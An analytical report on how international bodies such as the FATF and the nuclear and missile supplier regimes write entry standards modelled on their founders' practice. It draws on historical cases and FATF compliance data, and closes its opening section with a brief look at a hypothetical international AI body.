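# Entry standards written to match the founding members' existing practice

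## What an entry standard is, and the clubs that use one

An entry standard is the set of written conditions that a state must meet to join an international body. Organisations that aim at universal membership set few conditions. The United Nations Charter, for example, opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and can carry them out. Smaller bodies that governments create for one job, such as fighting money laundering or keeping missile parts from certain buyers, usually set more. They may require a state to have particular laws, join particular treaties or maintain a particular kind of agency.

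The nearest source for those terms is the practice of the founding members, the states that took part in setting up the body and writing its first rules. Founders know their own arrangements best and tend to believe that they work. Few governments would sign a rule that they would immediately breach. A state that applies ten years later may therefore have to show both that it would serve the body's purpose and that it resembles the founders. Usually a state that meets one condition also meets the other, so this way of writing standards attracts little notice. It causes difficulty when a state meets only one of them.

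### Three kinds of condition

A sailing club that lends boats to its members and wants both to return safely could admit only holders of the national sailing association's card. This is a status condition, a condition about what the applicant is or has signed. For states, the usual status condition is being party to a given treaty.

The club could instead require a certificate from a ten-week course, which is a form condition. A form condition for states requires them to have a certain kind of law, agency or procedure, such as a statute that makes money laundering a crime or an office that licenses arms exports.

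A result condition requires a state to achieve a specified effect by any means. For example, a sailing club could send an applicant round a buoy in a stiff breeze and judge only whether the boat comes back, regardless of how he held the tiller or who taught him.

Result conditions are the hardest to check, even though the result is what the body exists for. An examiner can read a statute in an afternoon, but nobody can count the money that criminals have laundered successfully. A country that has never leaked a centrifuge part may be careful, or may never have had a buyer who would misuse one. Form and status conditions stand in for results that are difficult to observe, and some are much better stand-ins than others.

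### The FATF and the four supplier regimes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering, which means passing off criminal proceeds as honest income. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, established it in 1989, according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. In 2001 its remit expanded to include terrorist financing. Its forty Recommendations cover what governments should criminalise, what banks must find out about their customers and how supervisors should watch the banks. When Iceland and Singapore joined in 1991, the FATF reported that its members now included all the countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and the other major financial centres. Today the FATF lists 38 member jurisdictions, and the European Commission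 and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the Plenary, the meeting of all members, decides on membership by consensus.

The other clubs are the four supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that agree to control sales of sensitive technology. All four admit new members by consensus.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an export-control regime that covers nuclear material, equipment and technology, as well as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted its creation, and seven suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, first met in London in 1975. The group now has 48 participating governments, making it the largest export-control regime (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Under a procedure adopted in 1993, members must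 reach consensus on inviting a new state. The new state must also accept the group's export Guidelines in full, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The G7 governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, two years before they launched the FATF. The MTCR restricts sales of rockets, cruise missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and of the parts and know-how for making them. The strictest controls apply to systems able to carry 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres.

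Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and bought ingredients for them from Western companies. Fifteen countries came to the first meeting. The group now controls chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for turning either into weapons.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including advanced electronics. It began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, Russia among them. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

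None of these five bodies rests on a treaty. The FATF's mandate states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group uses "participating government" instead of "member state" for this reason. This report uses "member" for all five. An applicant that meets every written condition will be considered but has no legal claim to a seat. Decisions need consensus, so each existing member holds what U4 calls a de facto veto.

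What a refused state loses depends on the club. A country outside the FATF is still held to the FATF's rules. Regional bodies on the same model review it, and a poor review can put it on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of customers from that country. But it has no seat of its own where the members write the rules. The FATF has recently begun to give some non-members temporary seats. The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative* (2026) reports that the three countries will take part in FATF meetings as guests for a year from October 2026, under a scheme aimed at regions with few FATF members.

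A country outside a supplier regime, by contrast, has not promised to follow the regime's guidelines, but it can choose to. Israel once formally notified the NSG that it was following the group's guidelines without participating in the group, according to Hibbs's *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (2016), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington. So a regime can sometimes get the conduct it wants from a state it has not admitted.

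The published terms of these clubs mix the three kinds of condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether a state can supply the controlled items and whether it belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every party except five recognised nuclear powers forgoes nuclear weapons, or to an equivalent agreement. Both are status conditions. The group also considers whether the state has an export-control system based in domestic law, which is a form condition, and whether that system gives effect to the state's commitment to act on the Guidelines. This last condition concerns results, because a statute that nobody enforces would not meet it.

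These are factors, not strict criteria. Hibbs stresses that the NSG has never declared that a newcomer must meet all of them, or any particular one, though in practice most members have met most of them. "Written conditions" can therefore mean anything from prerequisites to matters that members promise only to weigh. A looser list leaves more room for judgement and for motives that are not on it.

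The FATF first considers an applicant's status, requiring it to be "strategically important". U4, relying on an earlier study, explains this by such things as a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. The FATF then considers form, sending a high-level delegation to judge whether the country could reach a satisfactory level of technical compliance (the FATF's term for having the required laws and powers) within three years. The delegation also considers results, meaning how far the country has put the essential rules into practice.

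Some status conditions have a good reason behind them. A state with nothing nuclear to export, for example, has little to contribute to a group that restrains nuclear exports. The FATF's size test is harder to classify. A small country with excellent controls would fail it, but a body that wants influence over world finance has some reason to prefer members with large financial sectors.

### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful admission

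Suppose that an entry standard tested nothing except resemblance to the founders. An applicant could then meet one of four outcomes.

| | Would serve the body's purpose | Would not serve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles the founders** | Correct admission | Wrongful admission |
| **Does not resemble them** | Wrongful exclusion | Correct refusal |

Wrongful exclusion means refusing a state that would have served the body's purpose as well as its members do. The sailing club makes this error when it refuses a fisherman who has forty years at sea but no certificate. He is compared with the members as they are, some of whom may sail rather badly. Requiring him to show a level of skill that half the club could not show would be the same error, though less obvious.

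Wrongful admission means admitting a state that meets the conditions but does not serve the purpose. For example, a boating club might admit a man who has the right card but runs the boat onto the rocks.

The table exaggerates, because real standards test more than resemblance, but both errors have counterparts in nuclear affairs. NPT membership is reasonable evidence of good conduct because it brings binding duties and international inspection, but Hibbs observes that those duties have not deterred every party from cheating. France is an example of the other error. It helped found the NSG in 1975 but stayed outside the NPT until 1992, so for seventeen years it would have fallen short on the treaty factor that the group now applies to others. The NSG wrote that factor down only in 1997, five years after France joined the treaty.

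Wrongly admitting a state is also easier to notice than wrongly excluding one. A bad member's failures turn up in reviews and in the press, but nobody sees what a wrongly excluded state would have contributed. A body that learns only from its visible mistakes will probably tighten its terms over time, even where wrongful exclusion is the more common error.

Consensus is another reason for caution, because a member admitted by mistake can block later decisions. The European Leadership Network makes the related point that even sound admissions make agreement harder in the NSG. But a supplier regime that keeps out capable suppliers controls a shrinking share of the trade. When the NSG began, fewer than a dozen countries could produce the goods it controlled. By 2011, according to one member government's estimate cited by Hibbs, 110 countries could supply the dual-use items on its list, and more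 than half of them were outside the group. Wrongful exclusion therefore undermines the regime's purpose, as well as being unfair to the applicant.

### Three reasons for a refusal

A club may turn a state away because the state is unsafe. For example, its customs officers might let sensitive cargo through unchecked, or its banks might accept large amounts of cash without asking questions. Admitting such a state would undermine the club's purpose.

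A state may also fail the standard because the written terms describe only the members' way of achieving a result. It may achieve the same result through a ministry where the members have an independent agency, or through licensing rules where they have a criminal statute.

A member may also oppose the applicant for political reasons, over a border, an alliance or an old grievance. Because admission requires consensus, a single objection is enough to block the applicant, whatever its record.

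Official explanations for refusing an applicant seldom separate safety, difference and politics. A better guide is to ask what would have to change for the applicant to be admitted. If it would have to stop leaking goods or laundering money, the reason was safety. If it could get in by renaming an office or passing a law on the founders' pattern, without changing its results, the reason was its difference from the founders. If nothing the applicant did would help, but a change of government in a member country would, the reason was political.

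The categories sometimes overlap. Assessors may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar system works, and if the applicant could endanger others, that doubt is a reasonable ground for delay. The difference then justifies closer examination, but it does not show that the state is unsafe.

A political objection can also be presented as either of the other two. A government that wants to block a rival can point to a treaty on the list that the rival has not signed, without mentioning the rivalry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, says India's and Pakistan's bids to join the NSG failed because both countries are outside the NPT. Neither country meets that condition, but this does not establish why each government objected.

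Political motives can also work in an applicant's favour. Hibbs reports that some NSG members wanted India in for national and, in some cases, geostrategic reasons. He argues that deciding case by case makes this worse, because it encourages governments to argue for or against a candidate on grounds unrelated to export controls. A general policy would leave less room for such arguments. On this view, a written standard also gives an unpopular applicant something to cite in its favour, a benefit that critics of the standard can overlook.

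Membership can also depend on politics after admission. The FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and cited the war as the reason.

### The question for AI

Suppose governments set up a new international body for advanced AI, and its founders copied American or British practice into the entry terms. Which of the three reasons would keep states out?

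Both countries have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though each has since renamed its own. A rule that every member must have such an institute would be a form condition. A state that gave the same work to its telecommunications regulator would fail the condition only because it organized the work differently. A state where nobody could test a model would fail too. The founders might have a real safety concern about that state, but they might not if it neither builds advanced models nor houses the computers that run them. A third state might open an institute exactly like the founders', and a rival could still veto its entry.

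The remedy for a refusal depends on the reason for it. If a state was refused because its arrangements differ from the founders', the founders can redraft the terms to accept other arrangements that have the same effect. Redrafting can't remove a veto that rests on rivalry. A refusal on grounds of safety may need no remedy, because the entry terms are meant to keep out states that would endanger the others.

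## How the founders' existing rules become the written standard

Governments mostly draft entry standards behind closed doors, but *The Wolfsberg Process*, by Pieth and Aiolfi, describes how a group of large private banks wrote a similar standard. The banks first met in October 1999 to agree common rules against money laundering. The work sped up when the two leading banks decided to exchange their internal compliance rules. The group then identified what the rules had in common, built a standard on it and published the result a year later as the Wolfsberg Principles. Pieth and Aiolfi concede that the first version did not revolutionise customer checks.

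The banks could favour themselves without planning to, because they had to write a standard and already had manuals that served a similar purpose.

### Why founders copy their own rules

To change a law, a government has to find drafting time and a parliamentary majority, and it may have to fight people who have arranged their business around the old rule. If fifteen governments must agree on a standard, most of them can avoid that work by choosing one close to their existing rules.

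Existing rules also have a track record, which newly negotiated rules lack. Courts have interpreted them, officials know which clauses cause problems, and inspectors can ask to see the files.

Common rules also make cooperation easier. Many countries will extradite a suspect or hand over bank records only if the alleged act is a crime in both places. Two countries with good but different money-laundering laws may therefore be unable to help each other, while two with the same mediocre law could.

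This efficiency account of why founders codify their own practice explains why a group would settle on an existing rule, but it does little to explain whose. In 1967 Sweden paid to move its traffic from the left side of the road to the right because its neighbours drove on the right, although neither side was better. Mattli and Büthe make a similar point about technical product standards in *Setting International Standards* (2003). Most firms gain from having a common standard, but those whose own designs differ from it must pay to change, so firms benefit from proposing a standard early. Mattli and Büthe argue that European firms did this better than American ones because Europe's standards bodies form an orderly hierarchy that fits the international organisations, while America's compete with one another.

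One explanation is that the founders are serving their own interests. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Drezner argues that governments with large home markets can set the world's rules because everyone else wants to sell there. They prefer rules close to their own because changing domestic law is politically difficult. When the large powers agree but smaller states object, he expects the powers to write "club standards" in a small body they control and then press others to adopt them. Several of his examples come from finance, including the FATF.

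In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), Simmons likewise assumes that a dominant financial centre finds it easier to change foreign rules than its own. Whether it has to pressure other countries depends on what they gain by copying its rules. A bank with little capital looks unsafe, so other countries have some reason to adopt a stricter capital rule unprompted. They have less reason to copy strict rules on money laundering, because a country whose banks ask fewer questions may attract more deposits.

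Governments can push others to join a body without making an explicit threat. Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes "go-it-alone power", the ability of some governments to set up a body without waiting for the rest, which takes away everyone's option of keeping things as they were. A state may then join willingly, in the sense that it prefers being in to being out, and still wish the body had never existed.

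The two accounts often predict the same text. Hirsch (1986), in *"Dirty Money" and Swiss Banking Regulations*, noted that Swiss banks had to ask clients questions that banks elsewhere normally did not, and that clients might take these questions as a sign of mistrust. A country in that position would gain commercially if an international rule made every bank ask them. The rule might also catch more criminals, so the fact that a founder profits from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

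The founders' conduct is more informative than their likely motives. If they want only the efficiency gains, they should be willing to accept another rule that works as well, at least where they can check that it does. They should also have little reason to rush a rule through just before new members get a vote.

### A model with two founders

A small model shows how founders could wrongly exclude some applicants and wrongly admit others without intending to do either. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

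Give each country's existing practice a position *x* on a scale from 0 to 10. A higher number means a different way of doing things, and does not mean a better one. The founders choose a standard *s* that makes the weighted sum of their adjustment costs as small as possible:

*w*₁(*s* − *x*₁)² + *w*₂(*s* − *x*₂)²

The weights *w* stand for bargaining power. Squaring the distance means that a change twice as large costs four times as much. The sum is smallest when *s* is the weighted average of the founders' positions. If one founder is at 8 with weight 3 and the other at 6 with weight 1, then

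*s* = (3 × 8 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 7.5

The strong founder pays 0.25 to adjust and the weak one pays 2.25, nine times as much.

Suppose membership is worth 20 to each of two applicants, and joining costs (*s* − *x*)². Neither figure depends on an applicant's results. For an applicant at 7, the cost is 0.25, so it joins, although its results are poor and its banks launder a good deal of money. For an applicant at 2 with excellent results, the cost is 30.25, so it stays out. The body loses a useful member, even though nobody refused it.

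To bring in the applicant at 2, the founders would need a standard of about 6.5 or lower. The weighted average would fall that far only if the founder at 8 went from having three times the other founder's bargaining power to having less than a third of it.

The same numbers can illustrate Gruber's point. Suppose the founders' banks start to avoid customers from countries outside the club, which costs each outsider 11. The applicant at 2 would now lose 10.25 by joining (a benefit of 20 less a cost of 30.25) and 11 by staying out. It therefore joins, even though it is worse off than before the club existed, and the founders could easily mistake its accession for approval.

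The model leaves out a lot, including whether the founders' own practice works. It also doesn't account for real countries differing in many ways at once, or for the fact that a government can easily pass a law and then ignore it. Nor does it include what existing members gain or lose when another country joins. Under consensus, any of them can block a newcomer regardless of the model's result.

Instead of averaging, founders can also write a standard that accepts either 8 or 6, so neither of them has to change. The applicant at 7 then has an adjustment burden of 1, and the applicant at 2 can join by moving to 6, with a burden of 16. But the members no longer share a single rule, which defeats part of the purpose of a common standard.

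### The FATF's Recommendations of 1990

The FATF's first text contains several such choices, and its drafters worked fast. *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations* (Zagaris, 1989) reports that the task force first met on 18 September 1989 and planned to finish the first phase by the following April. The British government announced on 19 April 1990 that the report was out, according to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. Experts from fifteen countries had contributed to the report's forty recommendations, and the government said the United Kingdom had played "a leading role".

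The FATF had only seven months to write its forty rules, and much of the material already existed. According to the FATF's (1990) summary, the report presented existing national programmes alongside recommendations for improving them. The G7 had also invited eight other countries, partly for their experience of fighting money laundering. Drawing on that experience and starting from a survey of existing law probably led the group to write rules that resembled existing law.

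Founders also shaped the text by leaving things out. Pieth and Aiolfi, in *Anti-Money Laundering*, a comparative study of four financial centres, say that the Americans proposed the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1988 and that France opposed it. France revived the idea at the Paris summit a year later, on condition that it held the first chairmanship and that the work covered tax offences. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria would support the effort only if it excluded tax, and the founders compromised by leaving tax out. Tax crimes entered the FATF's rules only in 2012, according to *Anti-money laundering*, a page by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye.

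#### The Swiss code of 1977

Under Recommendation 12, countries were to make their banks identify customers, whether by law, by regulation, by an agreement between supervisors and banks, or by a self-regulatory agreement among the banks. Switzerland's approach to customer identification helps explain the last two options, which otherwise look odd in a text about fighting organised crime.

After a banking scandal at Chiasso, on the Italian border, the Swiss National Bank and the Swiss Bankers Association drew up a code of conduct in 1977. The code was a private contract, and every Swiss bank was a party to it. Several of the Swiss rules reappear in the FATF's report, which came out four years after Hirsch described them.

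| FATF text of 1990 | Swiss rules in 1986, as Hirsch describes them |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 12: identify customers | Banks must take all reasonable measures to identify clients |
| Recommendation 13: find out who is behind an account, especially one held by a "domiciliary" company | Banks must identify whoever controls a "domiciliary corporation", a company with no premises or operating staff of its own |
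| Recommendation 15: examine the background of large, unusual transactions with no apparent economic purpose | Banks must know the "economic background" of important or unusual operations (a duty from rulings under the banking law, not from the code) |
| Recommendation 19: a bank that suspects a customer, and does not report him, should close his accounts | Banks that discover irregular dealings must break off the relationship at once |

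The word "domiciliary" is the best clue to the Swiss influence, since few English-speaking bankers would have chosen it. Pieth and Aiolfi state that the Swiss code influenced sections of the Forty Recommendations, but they do not say that it explains the self-regulatory wording in Recommendation 12. That link is a fairly safe inference.

The code fits both of the unusual options. While the National Bank was a party to it, the code was an agreement between a public authority and the banks. Hirsch expected the National Bank to drop out of any replacement after June 1987, which would leave an agreement among the banks alone. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Combating money laundering* confirms that the association now issues the code itself. According to Public Eye, Switzerland had no money-laundering act for its financial sector in force until 1998. If the text had required law or regulation,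 Switzerland might have been in breach of a rule that its own banks had helped to inspire.

The code's track record could help drafters only if they also looked at its known weakness. If a lawyer or accountant certified that he knew the real owner of an account, the bank did not need the name. Hirsch observed that clients were increasingly using this exception, so some banks in effect did not know their customers.

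The Swiss ideas may have reached the FATF partly through the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from the main financial centres meet. The Committee told banks to know their customers in its December 1988 statement on money laundering, and Pieth and Aiolfi think the Swiss code influenced that statement too. The Committee wanted principles consistent with "differences in national supervisory practice", which allowed much the same latitude as Recommendation 12.

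#### "Permitted or required"

Under Recommendation 16, banks that suspected a customer's money came from crime should be "permitted or required" to report their suspicion. A country therefore met the standard whether it required banks to report or only allowed them to.

Much of this probably comes from British practice. Pieth and Aiolfi trace the reporting rules to UK guidance notes. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, add that UK legislation of the 1980s protected bankers from civil liability for reporting their suspicions. This protection matters most where reporting is optional, because a banker who volunteers information about a client may otherwise be sued.

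In 1996 the FATF made reporting obligatory, so countries that applied later no longer had the choice the founders had been given. Members still kept some of their own practices. According to Pieth and Aiolfi, the Netherlands asked banks to report transactions that were merely unusual, while France, Germany and Switzerland required reports only when banks actually suspected wrongdoing.

#### Did the FATF export American law?

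Recommendation 24 does not fit well with the common description of the FATF's rules as American law sent abroad. American banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000 since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, according to *Significant International AMLCFT Events*, a chronology by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. This was the most distinctive American rule in the field, and by 1990 American banks had followed it for nearly twenty years. Recommendation 24 asked other countries only to consider whether a similar system would be feasible and useful.

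Pieth and Aiolfi report that the American delegation of autumn 1989 wanted control over flows of money, in cash and, so far as possible, by wire, and did not want to promote customer checks or reports of suspicion. American banks regarded customer checks as intrusive, costly and European. The supervisors of Britain, France and Switzerland jointly made a deal with their American counterparts. The Europeans got their rules for banks into the text, in return for the other countries' endorsement of the Vienna Convention, which the Americans wanted. This 1988 United Nations drug-trafficking treaty committed states to make laundering drug money a crime, confiscate the proceeds and share information.

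Even the criminal-law half had precedents outside the United States. The United States made money laundering a crime in 1986, and Britain's Drug Trafficking Offences Act did the same for drug money that year. The Swiss parliament passed its own offence on 23 March 1990, four weeks before the FATF report came out, on a proposal the government had adopted before the Paris summit. Some founders were thus changing their laws as they wrote the standard, and they may not all have met it when it was published.

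American influence shows more clearly in the choice of forum. According to Halliday and colleagues, the United States proposed a task force because negotiating the Vienna Convention had been exhausting and it did not want the United Nations to hold the new powers. The United States got the kind of body it wanted and achieved its main criminal-law aims, but the duties that banks deal with every day came largely from Europe, so "exported US law" describes perhaps half of the text.

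This division of credit rests heavily on Pieth and Aiolfi. A foundation set up by foreign banks in Switzerland commissioned their comparative study, and the foreword says critics treat the country unfairly. Public Eye, which has no interest in favoring Swiss banks, also credits the United States with cash checks, Switzerland with customer identification and Britain with reports of suspicion, but it may be repeating the standard account. The wording of Recommendation 24 supports the same division and is better evidence because anyone can read it.

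The founders of the FATF often put their different practices side by side, whereas the model averages them. The text also left gaps for countries to fill. The FATF's 1996 revision still spoke of allowing "a measure of flexibility rather than prescribing every detail". That helped any newcomer whose arrangements resembled those of at least one founder. But flexible wording can also make a standard easier to evade. As countries put the rules into practice in the 1990s, they produced what Pieth and Aiolfi call a patchwork, and launderers profited from the differences between financial centres.

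### The US–UK bank-capital agreement

American and British regulators had been more forceful about bank capital, the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. After Latin American governments began to default on their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, would undercut them.

In January 1987 the American banking agencies and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal that set a common definition of capital and required banks to hold more of it against riskier loans. Britain had weighted loans by risk since 1980, while the United States had used a flat ratio, so the Americans made much of the change in method.

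The other members of the Basel Committee had discussed a common approach for years without agreeing on one. They now faced the prospect that Britain and the United States would apply their own terms to foreign banks in London and New York. Japan reached an understanding with the two countries later in 1987, the committee published a draft that December, and the Basel Accord followed in July 1988. It required international banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

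The two-country text changed before it became the Accord. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen in value, and the Accord let banks count 45 per cent of such unrealised gains towards a second, looser tier of capital. West German supervisors had wanted a stricter definition, and the separate first tier partly met that demand. Japan and West Germany had enough influence to get the rules adjusted to their circumstances. Governments that adopted the Accord later, without a seat on the committee, accepted it as written.

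Oatley and Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American officials wanted to satisfy Congress without leaving American banks at a disadvantage, and that the Accord did this by shifting costs onto the Japanese. Simmons gives more weight to the market, which would have rewarded well-capitalised banks anyway. The order of events favours Oatley and Nabors, because years of discussion produced little until two governments went ahead on their own. Simmons's view more easily explains why the Accord later spread to more than a hundred countries, although some of those countries must also have worried about their banks' access to London and New York.

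### The European Community's fisheries rules

The six founding members of the European Community had no common practice on fish to copy. They had put fish under the same treaty heading as farm produce in 1957, and the Commission had proposed a common policy in 1968. The governments left the matter open until Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway, which had much richer fishing grounds, were about to negotiate entry. The Six agreed on the outline of a policy on 30 June 1970, the day the talks opened, and adopted the regulations in October.

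The central rule gave every member's boats equal access to every other member's waters, so a French trawler could fish off Scotland and a Scottish one off Brittany. Because the applicants landed far more fish than the Six and had most of the good fishing waters, the rule mainly benefited the Six. The applicants had to accept existing Community law as a condition of entry. If the Six had waited until after the enlargement to adopt the policy, the new members would have had votes on it.

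Of all the cases here, this one best fits the self-serving account. The Six could defend equal access on principle, since it follows quite naturally from the ban on discrimination by nationality in the Community's founding treaty. But that ban dated from 1957, so it doesn't explain why the governments found agreement so urgent in June 1970.

The applicants won a ten-year delay. The accession treaty of 1972 let a member reserve the waters within six miles of its coast, and in some areas twelve, for boats that traditionally fished there. After ten years the general rule would apply unless the members agreed otherwise. Norway's fisheries minister resigned over the terms, and in September 1972 Norwegian voters rejected membership by 53.5 per cent to 46.5, with fishing one reason among several. Like the applicant at 2 in the model, Norway could have joined but decided against it on the terms offered.

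### Japan and the "standard of civilisation"

Founders can hold newcomers to their own practice without writing the standard down. In the nineteenth century European governments, and later the United States, granted full legal equality only to states they considered civilised. Gong reconstructs their test in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). A state had to protect life, property and trade, above all for foreigners. It needed an organised government that could defend the country, and it had to follow international law, publish its laws and run proper courts. It also had to maintain permanent diplomatic relations and conform broadly to Western customs, which ruled out practices such as polygamy and slavery.

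Japan was among the countries that this standard excluded. In 1858 it signed treaties with the United States, Britain and other powers under which foreigners accused of crimes in Japan were tried by their own consuls, and Japan could not set its own tariffs. The United States judged Japanese law unfit for American citizens while still permitting slavery at home, which it did until 1865.

The foreigners' worries were partly prejudice, but Japanese courts did use torture to obtain confessions until 1879. The powers asked for much more than an end to such abuses. A draft agreement of 1887 would have put foreign judges in Japanese courts and committed Japan to legal codes on "Western principles". It caused such an outcry in Japan that the foreign minister resigned.

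Japan adopted much of the Western pattern anyway. A French adviser drafted the criminal code that came into force in 1882, and by 1898 Japan had completed a civil code that drew heavily on German models. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts, but only from 1899, which left time for the new codes to take effect. British worries about Russia may partly explain Britain's consent. Japan's victory in its war with China cannot explain it, because the two governments signed days before the fighting broke out.

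Japan imposed similar terms on Korea in a treaty of 1876, long before it escaped them itself. The treaty exempted Japanese residents of Korea from local courts, just as Westerners were exempt in Japan.

Even states that met the standard were not fully accepted. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan proposed that the League of Nations Covenant recognise the equality of nations. Eleven of the seventeen delegates on the drafting commission voted in favour, but Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that the amendment needed a unanimous vote.

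## What the FATF's founders met themselves and what later applicants must meet

After publishing its forty Recommendations in April 1990, the FATF began checking whether its members followed them. Each member answered an annual questionnaire about its laws. Members also took turns undergoing a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other member countries visited, interviewed officials and drafted a report for all the members to discuss.

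The early checks were fairly gentle. In 1990–91 members only had to answer yes or no on a questionnaire about whether they had carried out each Recommendation or intended to. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992), the answers did not give a very informative or objective picture of progress. The first round of evaluations, from 1992 to 1995, stressed what countries had achieved, and the FATF published summaries but kept the full reports confidential. The second round, from 1996 to 1999, focused on how effectively members had implemented the rules.

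### The members' record from 1993 to 1999

After both rounds, the FATF reviewed the results for the 26 countries and territories that had been members throughout. The table shows how many complied.

| Requirement | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory financial Recommendations (average) | 10 | 16 | 18 | about 20 |
| Mandatory Recommendations on international cooperation (average) | 13 | 18 | about 19 | about 22 |
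| Laundering drug money is a crime | 15 | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Laundering the proceeds of other serious crimes is a crime | 10 | 16 | 19 | 24 |

The financial Recommendations include rules on identifying customers, keeping records and reporting suspicions. Three years after the FATF published them, an average of 10 of its 26 members fully complied with each Recommendation.

These counts are rough because the evaluation reports did not cover every Recommendation, so the FATF also relied on members' own accounts, which probably overstate their compliance. The FATF tightened the Recommendations in 1996, and from 1997 it counted a member as compliant only if the rules covered money changers, stockbrokers, insurers and money-transfer firms as well as banks, so the slow progress after 1996 may hide some real improvement. In the last row, a member without the wider offence in 1993 was not yet in breach,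 because the FATF did not require the offence to cover more than drug money until 1996.

Much of the improvement came between 1993 and 1994. European law may explain part of it, because eighteen FATF members belonged to the European Community or the planned European Economic Area, and a Community directive required them to have money-laundering rules in place by January 1993. If the directive caused most of that year's improvement, the FATF's own reviews deserve less credit for it.

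#### Founders and early joiners

Fifteen of the 26 were founders: the G7 countries, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The other eleven had joined by the end of 1991. The FATF's averages combine the two groups, but even if every member that complied in 1993 was a founder, on average at least five of the fifteen founders fell short of each mandatory financial rule. The number was probably higher, since some of the compliant members must have been later members.

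The FATF named both founders and later joiners as late on its main legal rules. Turkey, a joiner, was the last to make laundering drug money a crime. Japan, a founder, and Singapore, a joiner, were the last to extend the offence to other serious crimes, in the second half of 1999. Among the founders, Spain still did not fully meet the rule on confiscating criminal proceeds, and Switzerland had not ratified the Vienna Convention on drug trafficking, although the first Recommendation required it. Switzerland had carried out the Convention's money-laundering provisions, so it met the substance of the rule but not the requirement to ratify. France was in a similar position for years with the nuclear treaty.

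Three of those five were founders, about the same proportion as in the membership as a whole. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that the founders complied sooner than the countries that joined later.

The 1992 reviews of individual members are consistent with this. France had passed its main law in July 1990, three months after the FATF report, and its reviewers thought it went further than the Recommendations in many respects. Sweden had criminalised laundering the proceeds of any crime, but until shortly before its review it had seen no need for specific measures against money laundering. Swedish banks had no duty to report suspicions, and the government was still preparing a bill.

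The 1990 standard described what some founders already did and gave the others a target. The slower founders worked towards it as members and could vote on changes to the rules in the meantime. Their main advantage over later applicants was that they had more time to meet the standard.

Members also had considerable freedom over how to comply. By 1999 they all had a money-laundering offence, but the FATF found that these offences differed widely. British and Italian law covered the proceeds of all crimes. The United States used a list of more than 130 crimes, Canada one of 45 and Greece one of 20. Austria and Switzerland used the length of the possible prison sentence to decide which crimes counted. Several Nordic countries had adapted the old crime of receiving stolen goods. A newcomer with almost any of these arrangements could point to a member with a similar one. The condition was therefore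 easier to meet than one that copied a single founder's statute.

### What the FATF asked of later applicants

In June 1992 the FATF announced that it would not admit more members for the time being, so that it could keep working efficiently. At the time, about a quarter of its members required banks to report suspicions. A few still forbade such reports, which violated even the lenient wording of 1990.

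The FATF reopened its membership at the end of the decade. Jackson (2005), in *The Financial Action Task Force*, a report for the US Congress, lists what a country then needed in order to join:

1. A political commitment to carry out the Recommendations within three years, and to undergo annual self-assessments and two rounds of mutual evaluation.
2. Full and active membership of the FATF-style body for its region.
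3. Strategic importance.
4. A law that already made it a crime to launder the proceeds of drug trafficking and other serious crimes.
5. A rule that already obliged financial institutions to identify their customers and report unusual or suspicious transactions.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2012) still listed these conditions seven years later. Number 1 is a promise, 2 and 3 are status conditions, and 4 and 5 are form conditions. None of them requires the country to have less money laundering as a result, though evaluators could consider how well the system worked.

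The three-year limit is stricter than the founders' timetable. If it had applied to them from April 1990, it would have run out in April 1993, when on average still only 10 members complied with each financial rule.

The regional condition was also new, and most founders could not have met it. The FATF's regional bodies did not exist when it was set up, and the Council of Europe's review committee was created for countries outside the FATF. The FATF still had a reasonable case for the condition, because it wanted its larger new members to help their neighbours.

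The third condition, strategic importance, is harder to reconcile with the earlier admissions. Iceland, which had joined as a member of the OECD, had about a quarter of a million people and a small banking system. A country of that size outside the OECD would have had trouble meeting the condition a decade later.

The word "already" in the last two conditions made the biggest difference. Argentina had long punished the laundering of drug money, but it extended the offence to the proceeds of other crimes only in April 2000. The FATF admitted Argentina that June, along with Brazil and Mexico. Japan, a founding member, had made the same change less than a year earlier and would have failed the fourth condition for its first decade as a member.

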